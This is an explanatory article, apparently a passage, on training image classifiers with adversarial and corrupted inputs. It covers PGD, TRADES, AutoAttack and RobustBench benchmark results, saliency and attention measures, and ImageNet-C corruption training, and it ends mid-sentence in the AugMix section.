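# Training image classifiers on perturbed inputs: robustness to attacks and corruptions, and changes in where networks look

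## Perturbed inputs and the meanings of attention

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled photographs. A network can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when somebody alters a picture slightly, or when fog, a moving camera or heavy file compression has degraded it. Researchers have found that including altered pictures in the training can make a network more robust, meaning better at classifying altered pictures. They have also reported that this training changes which parts of a picture the network relies on, which they often call a change in the network's "attention". It is harder to tell whether the change in attention explains the robustness, partly because "attention" has several technical meanings.

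### One photograph, damaged in two ways

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with one value each for red, green and blue, the list holds 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The classifier takes this list and returns a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct category gets a low probability. The algorithm uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A gradient can also be calculated with respect to the pixels. Attackers use this pixel gradient to find changes to the image that cause errors, and other researchers display it as a picture of which pixels matter to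 the network's output.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. For every network they studied, they found changes that worked and that people could hardly see. Random damage is far less effective. In their tests on handwritten digits, Gaussian noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable still left 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

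The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel value to move every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that raised the loss, which they called the fast gradient sign method. The amount was one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and the GoogLeNet network then classified the panda as a gibbon (recounted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

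Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such small changes do so much damage. An attacker who can change each input by ε chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. For a 224-by-224 color image with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that is about 47. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.12, when all weights have the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear around any given image for the same thing to happen.

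If the same panda is photographed in fog or out of focus, the picture changes far more than it did under the attack. The change is easy to see, but nobody computed it to fool the network. Changes like this are called common corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-C test set, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. The corruptions are broadly grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Most have everyday causes. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves, and blocky artefacts when software compresses a file as a JPEG.

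Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the kinds of damage likely to affect a camera's images. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, so a classifier fails on an image if any change within the permitted size causes an error. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack of a stated size. Robust accuracy can overstate adversarial robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed.

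### Perturbation budgets

The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the maximum permitted size of a change, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The l-infinity norm measures a change by the largest amount any single value moves. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the picture move at once, each by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attackers must clip the result to valid pixel intensities, so values near the ends of the scale have less room to move.

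The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it caps the total change, which an attacker can concentrate in one place or spread out. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and an l2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the l2 limit allows a change of 127 steps of 1/255 in one value, or a little over 2 steps in each of the 3,072 values.

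Robust accuracies measured under these two budgets cannot be compared directly, because an attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 steps has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. A suitable budget also depends on the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 0.25, or about 64 steps, on handwritten digits. Changes that large would badly degrade a photograph, but the digits stay legible because they are nearly pure black and white. Common corruptions are graded by severity level instead of a budget, and *RobustBench* ranks models on them separately.

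### Two kinds of training

Adversarial training means training a model on worst-case perturbations computed against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight in their loss to clean images and to fast-gradient-sign versions of the same images, which they recomputed continually as the network changed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the procedure as a min-max problem. An inner search looks for the change within the perturbation budget that raises the loss most, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The inner search uses projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times.

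Corruption training uses images altered by noise, blur, or mixtures of transformations, applied by a fixed or random process that does not depend on the model. It takes less computation than adversarial training because it requires no search. An early control experiment shows that training on random noise may give little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same type of digit classifier on random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% with no special training and 17.9% with adversarial training. The linear argument predicts this result, because noise that cancels out rarely presents the network with a hard case.

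Some papers nevertheless use "adversarial training" for both procedures. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs to which they had applied Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial training, but it is corruption training, because they made the images without using the network. They tested the resulting models on blurred, noisy and clean pictures, not on attacks. A reader who took the title in the older sense would therefore credit training on blurred images with protection against attacks that the paper did not measure. Authors also use terms for the outcome loosely. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that they often treat "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" as the same thing.

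### Four measurements called attention

When a paper reports that training changed where a network looks, it may be reporting on any of at least four measurements.

The first meaning of attention is the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated one category's score with respect to every pixel value, took the absolute values, and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel. The result, called a saliency map, shows where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. It measures sensitivity only at that exact image.

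Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image and produce a stack of grids at each layer showing where each filter responded. At a late layer, the method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. The result is a blurry heat map, 14 by 14 cells in their main example, of the regions whose features support the chosen class. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM gives up resolution in exchange for information about the class, whereas raw pixel gradients tend to be noisy.

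Self-attention maps exist only in transformers. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and adds one extra element, the class token, which the network uses to produce its final answer. In each layer, every element computes its similarity to every other element. A softmax function turns these similarities into weights that sum to one, and the weights determine how much information the element takes from each of the others. A self-attention map is one such set of weights, showing where one element drew its information from in one layer. The base model has 12 layers with 12 parallel attention units in each, so a single image yields 144 full tables of weights. Researchers often show only the class token's weights in the last layer, or combine the layers using a method called attention rollout, which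 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes as empirically motivated but without theoretical justification.

The fourth measurement is behavioural. An experimenter alters a region of the image, for example by covering the object with a grey square or pasting it onto a different background, and measures how much the prediction changes. The size of the change is the network's foreground or background reliance. This measurement comes closest to what most people mean by "the network uses the background". However, the result depends on what replaces the region, and an image with a panda-shaped grey patch is unlike anything in the training set.

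A small invented network shows how a saliency map can disagree with a behavioural test that removes parts of the image. The network's input is two numbers between 0 and 1, p for the panda's region of a photograph and b for the bamboo behind it. Its "panda" score is 10 × min(2p, 1) + b, and its score for the rival category "bear" is always 5. When p = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the panda term is already at its maximum, so a slight change in p does not affect the score. The gradient is therefore 0 for the panda and 1 for the bamboo, and the saliency map highlights only the bamboo. But setting b to 0 lowers the "panda" score only from 10.8 to 10, while setting p to 0 lowers it to 0.8 and changes the answer to "bear".

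Suppose that retraining changes the score to 10p + b. The gradient is now 10 for the panda and 1 for the bamboo, so the saliency map now highlights the object. The network's behaviour has hardly changed, since deleting either region gives the same answer as before, but the network is less robust. An attacker who could shift both numbers needed a perturbation of about 0.66 to change the first network's answer to "bear", and needs only about 0.44 for the second. This example shows that a saliency map can move toward the object while the network becomes easier to fool, though it doesn't imply that real networks behave this way.

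Methods for mapping where a network looks also disagree on real networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran several methods on one vision transformer and the same 1,000 photographs, and checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the object. A random point does so 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 93%, the plain input gradient 65% and attention rollout 64%. Grad-CAM therefore suggests that the network concentrates on objects, while rollout suggests that it barely does. On a stricter test, which measures the share of the whole map that lies on the object's outline, Grad-CAM scored 56% and the gradient 30%, against 18% for chance.

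Such scores show whether a map matches the object, but the network may be using the background. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) instead compares maps with the network's behaviour, by blanking out patches one at a time in the order each map ranks them and tracking the effect on the prediction. Rollout did worst of the four methods tested, at 0.27 on ImageNet against 0.38 for the best. Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.254 between Grad-CAM maps and the effect of covering patches, even on the convolutional networks Grad-CAM was built for, although the earlier methods they compared did worse. They also attacked a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner, and Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still marked the right animals. They count this as a strength of the method, but it also means that a map for the true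 category can still mark the right object when the network's decision has changed completely.

Even when a paper names its method, readers may not know exactly what it measured. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, point out that a transformer has no single equivalent of the convolutional grids that Grad-CAM needs, and that reasonable choices of layer, features and weighting give well over 100 different maps from one standard model. Of the 175 papers they audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Comparing heat maps from before and after is of little use unless both were made with the same choices.

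### Three claims

The literature on perturbed training makes three claims, often in the same paragraph. The robustness claim is that such training raises accuracy on altered images. Testing this requires comparing two networks that differ only in their training, under an attack or set of corruptions stated in advance, but it does not require measuring attention.

The attention claim is that training on perturbed inputs changes which parts of an image a network relies on. This is four claims, one for each measurement, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser, with the gradient concentrated on fewer pixels. This observation is about sensitivity, and it leaves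 open whether removing the background would change the network's output.

Comparing networks before and after training cannot establish that the change in attention causes the robustness, however many networks show both effects, because training might produce each separately. Lunk and colleagues treat the sparse maps as a surprising by-product, since adversarial training does not explicitly aim for them. Testing for causation requires changing attention in some other way and checking whether robustness follows. If attention does cause robustness, a network pushed into the same attention pattern without training on perturbed images should become harder to fool, and a network trained on perturbed images but held to its old pattern should lose some of its protection.

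## Benchmark results for training on worst-case perturbations

Researchers have tested the robustness claim more than the other two, at least for adversarial training. They have run the same attack on nearly two hundred adversarially trained networks at fixed perturbation budgets, so the size of the effect is well known on a few datasets. This took some years because many early robustness figures were far too high.

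### The training loop

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues wrote the min-max problem of adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image with correct label y, f_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is the change to the image, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization searches for the worst permitted change, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights.

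Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With an l-infinity budget, each update of the weights goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, and move the value by a fixed step in that direction.
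4. Clip the result, pulling back any value that is now more than ε from its original or outside the 0-to-255 scale.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, often ten.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the finished images, using their correct labels.

Suppose a pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive every time, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and clipping returns it to 108. It stays there while the gradient remains positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn the gradient negative, the next step takes the value down to 106. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it would have moved the value straight from 100 to 108 and could not have corrected the direction later.

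The search for worst-case perturbations makes adversarial training slow. Ten rounds of search need ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

### TRADES: accuracy plus stability

Zhang and colleagues begin by splitting a network's error on attacked images into two parts that add up exactly to the total. Natural error comes from images the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. Boundary error comes from images it classifies correctly when unaltered, but which lie so close to the boundary between two categories that a permitted change carries them across.

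Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′))

The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), compares the network's output on the clean image with the correct label. The stability term penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on the perturbed image x′. It does not use the label, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled photographs. At x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so a search that started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from the clean image plus a small random perturbation.

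The factor 1/λ sets how heavily training penalizes predictions that change when the input is perturbed. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18, raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy, measured with a 20-step PGD attack, from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it from 1 to 5 cut clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6 points. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the same range of settings.

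Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between strips exactly as wide as the perturbation budget. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on unperturbed points, but always wrong once an attacker pushes each point into the next strip. A classifier that answers "positive" every time is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. In this example, though, the attacker's move also changes which label is correct. Benchmark budgets are supposed to be small enough to prevent this, so the example shows that the trade-off can exist but doesn't establish whether it exists for photographs.

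### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

*RobustBench* states that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, which is NP-hard to compute even for very small networks. Every published figure therefore depends on how strong the attack was, and for years each group chose and tuned its own attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD as a test. The first is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which the experimenter has to guess. The second is its usual loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct category. For example, if a network gives the right category a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 1, the right category has a probability of 0.73. Multiplying all the network's scores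 by 100 leaves its answers unchanged but brings this probability so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. The gradient then becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network appears robust when it isn't, a problem called gradient masking.

PGD failed on one published CIFAR-10 model because almost all of its gradient entries were zero. Croce and Hein found that dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD work again. The original model had 79.7% accuracy under an attack that used cross-entropy, but 40.2% under their full set of attacks.

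AutoAttack, the proposed replacement, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when too few recent steps have raised the loss. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a new loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the network's output scores, so masked gradients cannot stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

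Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Adversarial training remained effective. Robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.0% for the model of Madry and colleagues, and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES.

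Other entries on the RobustBench leaderboard did much worse. *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (2019) reported 68.7% robust accuracy, which would have been well ahead of other results at the time, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.5%, below the model of Madry and colleagues. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fell from 32.3% to 0.28%. A model by Pang and colleagues had 89.5% accuracy under the attack with cross-entropy loss and zero under the attack with the new loss.

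AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The *RobustBench* team noticed that Square Attack, which has the least information about the network, had lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the attacks that use gradients, a typical sign of gradient masking. They ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks do.

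The leaderboard also excludes some kinds of defence because no standard test works reliably on them. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. For these models, it records the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained, whether with AutoAttack or a stronger attack.

AutoAttack has been criticised as both too weak and too strong. In its review of evaluation methods, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch its altered images almost every time. This objection matters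 more for estimating how often real attacks would succeed than for comparing training methods. AutoAttack also doesn't try to avoid detectors, so the detection results may not apply to an attacker who does.

### From 0% to 75% on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the RobustBench setting with the most entries allows an l-infinity budget of 8/255. In the April 2026 list, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, is 0.0%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

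The top model on that list comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The list does not include a later result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, and ran AutoAttack on it themselves. The last column of the table is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which equals Zhang and colleagues' boundary error, measured with AutoAttack.

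| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 points |
| Madry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 points |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 points |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79 points |

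A WideResNet is a convolutional network whose name gives its depth and width, so WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. TRADES used the same network as Madry and colleagues, with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Its loss function trades clean accuracy for robustness. Its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower than theirs, but attacks reduced its accuracy by 11.3 points less.

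The later gains differ in that clean and robust accuracy rose together. Most came from bigger networks and more training images, while the training loop changed little. Some pairs of entries on RobustBench come close to isolating the effect of each.

The best evidence on network size comes from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), in which Gowal and colleagues trained three networks using 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 58.5% for a small ResNet-18 variant, 63.4% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for WideResNet-70-16. Size helps much less when images are scarce. In a 2020 paper, WideResNet-70-16 reached only 57.1% when trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. Adding outside images raised its robust accuracy to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%.

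The quality of the synthetic images also matters. They come from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures resembling a training set. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues used a better generator than Gowal and colleagues had. With the same WideResNet-70-16, the same number of passes through the data and half as many synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 66.1% to 70.7% and clean accuracy from 88.7% to 93.3%.

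Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2. Trained only on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy. When 90% of the images were synthetic, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The 40-step PGD attack used to measure robust accuracy probably overstates it somewhat, but not by nearly enough to explain a 17-point gain. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, because a transformer trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 photographs learns their peculiarities, and a larger supply of images prevents this.

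According to Wu and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images instead of the 50 million used by Wang and colleagues, a better generator, a slightly larger network, and 10,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000. Robust accuracy rose by 3 points, but we can't tell how much each change contributed because all four were made together.

Longer training improved results in the transformer experiments. ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% after 2,000 passes and 72.5% after 6,000. ViT-L/2, which has three and a half times as many weights, reached 72.2% after 2,000 passes, so tripling the training time helped slightly more than using the larger network. ViT-L/2 reached the final 74.97% after 10,000 passes (another table in the paper gives 74.94%).

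Wu and colleagues consider their result strong evidence that transformers outperform WideResNets, because they used fewer and lower-quality synthetic images than Bartoldson and colleagues. However, their transformer's lead over the WideResNet is 2.1 percentage points on clean images and only 1.3 points under attack. The transformer therefore loses slightly more images to the attack, and its lead in robust accuracy comes entirely from its higher accuracy on clean images.

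### MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 entry with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench, at 75.28%, is a modified copy of the model by Bartoldson and colleagues. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes the modification, an operation that researchers can insert into a network after adversarial training but that interferes with gradients. When evaluators attacked the copy using a smooth approximation of the operation to calculate gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified model's 73.71%.

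Two other networks also lost their apparent improvement once the attack took MeanSparse into account. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised a model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the model's accuracy fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. In RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a model's accuracy rose from 42.67% to 44.78% and then fell to 42.25%.

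A MeanSparse model also leads on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it at 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255, half of that on CIFAR-10. Given the history above, the 62.12% is best read as an upper limit. Even so, progress on ImageNet has been large. The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, from 2019, had 63.4% clean and 27.6% robust accuracy.

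CIFAR-100 has proved harder. The best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, and Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy with ViT-L/2. The leaderboard no longer reflects the newest work. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that its most recent model dated from 2024.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust network's accuracy on clean images, but seldom report the same network's clean accuracy after standard training. Zhang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 both ways. Its clean accuracy was 95.3% after standard training and 85.5% after adversarial training by the method of Madry and colleagues, a drop of about 10 points.

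Bunzel tried to estimate this drop in accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. For each one, he looked up the published accuracy of a network with the same architecture and standard training. If there was none, he used a related architecture as a proxy. Of the 184 models he could match, 94 had only a proxy, so he also reported averages for the exact matches alone.

| Test setting | Models | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only | Exact matches |
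|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 41 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 10 |

Using proxies changes the result little on CIFAR-10 and not at all on ImageNet, where every match is exact. It changes the CIFAR-100 result considerably, and the figure of 17.5 points there looks too high. Bunzel puts the leading CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy, WideResNet-40-8. This implies that the proxy scores 95.34%, which is the figure he gives for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. His standard figure for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%. A CIFAR-10 number seems to have ended up in the CIFAR-100 comparison. If so, the 14.0 points from exact matches are the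 safer estimate, though they are based on only ten models.

*VanillaBench* also lists the MeanSparse copy as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under the best known attack. Using the higher figure does not affect the estimated drops in clean accuracy, which don't depend on robust accuracy.

The averages are also hard to interpret because they mix models from 2018 with models from 2024, and the newer ones have much higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 average 93.65%, against 87.49% for all 98. ViT-L/2, at 95.76%, is even more accurate on clean images than the network with standard training on RobustBench. This doesn't show that robust models now lose almost no clean accuracy, because that network is far smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard training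 reach 99.5%. Measuring how much clean accuracy the newest robust models lose would require giving the same architectures standard training on the same synthetic images. Bunzel takes his reference figures from published papers and public model collections, and leaves retraining for future work.

Training on worst-case perturbations has drawbacks beyond lower clean accuracy. *RobustBench* examined the l-infinity models available in 2021 and found that most were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for a standard network, and simply rescaling the scores removed much but not all of it. The models were also worse than standard networks at recognising when an image belonged to none of their categories. Protection varied by category, and accuracy under attack fell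 far more for images of deer than for most other categories.

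## Benchmark results for training on corrupted images

Some methods of training on corrupted images leave accuracy on clean images unchanged or raise it. Researchers usually test these methods on ImageNet-C or on smaller test sets built the same way.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and provide four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning a method before the final test.

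Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption c, with E_s,c as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is:

CE_c = (E_1,c + ... + E_5,c for the tested network) / (E_1,c + ... + E_5,c for AlexNet)

Mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A network can score above 100, as the small SqueezeNet does at 104.4.

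Most of the experiments below use ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that a standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 29.3% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, so its error rate is 70.7%. The corruption error is this rate divided by AlexNet's, which is 88.6%, giving about 80%. For brightness changes, the error rates are 32.0% for ResNet-50 and 56.5% for AlexNet, giving a corruption error of about 57%. ResNet-50's average corruption error over all fifteen corruptions is 76.7%.

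Dividing by AlexNet's error rates gives some corruptions more weight than others. One extra point of accuracy lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but by only 1.1 points for impulse noise, where AlexNet's error rate is 92.3%.

A network can also improve its mCE just by becoming more accurate in general. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 78.9% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to 60.8%. Corruption therefore raises ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's (37 points against 35), even though ResNet-50's mCE is much better. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second measure, relative mCE, subtracts clean error first, and ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet.

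### Gaussian noise and a learned noise generator

The simplest recipe adds random noise to training images. Earlier studies had found that this helped little with other kinds of damage, but Rusak and colleagues got much better results by tuning the strength of the noise and keeping many clean images in the training. They started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training as follows:

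1. Leave half of the images in each batch clean.
2. Add an independent random number to every colour value in the other half, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Clip the results to the valid range from 0 to 1.
4. Update the weights using the correct labels.

The best σ was about 0.5, which is half the full range of a colour value and stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. Part of the gain comes from training on a kind of noise that is also in the test. With the three noise corruptions left out of the test, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a little under half the full gain. When Rusak and colleagues drew σ from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses, accuracy on the full test was almost the same, at 49.2%, but accuracy without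 the noise corruptions was only 45.2%.

Their second method, Adversarial Noise Training, replaces the Gaussian distribution with one that a small network, the generator, learns. It falls between the two kinds of training that the earlier sections distinguish. The noise depends on the current classifier, as in adversarial training, but the generator looks for the worst distribution of noise, not the worst change to each image:

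min_θ max_φ E [ L(f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y) ], with δ drawn from p_φ

Here φ stands for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of noise it produces. The generator transforms random numbers separately at each pixel, so it cannot produce shapes or patterns. The method then scales the noise to a fixed l2 norm. These experiments use 135, about the average norm of clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

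The learned noise can cause errors at smaller sizes than Gaussian noise. For a standard ResNet-50, the median l2 length needed to cause an error was 39 with Gaussian noise and about 16 with learned noise. Both are much weaker than changes computed separately for each image. An attack of that kind, limited to an l2 length of 0.12, reduced the accuracy of the same type of network from 75.2% to 41.1%.

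Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the generator. Half of each batch is clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to noise it has already seen. A new generator starts from scratch three times in every pass through the data. The classifier reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, or 48.9% without the earlier generators. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, accuracy was 47.7%, only 0.6 points better than with plain Gaussian noise, so most of the method's advantage over Gaussian noise is on the noise corruptions.

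### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used many mild transformations instead of one strong kind of damage. These include rotation, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). To keep the training transformations separate from the test corruptions, they left out noise, blur and the operations they thought overlapped with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness.

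AugMix makes an altered image in four steps:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, and run the original image through each chain.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to one.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using these weights.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the original image.

The last two steps amount to:

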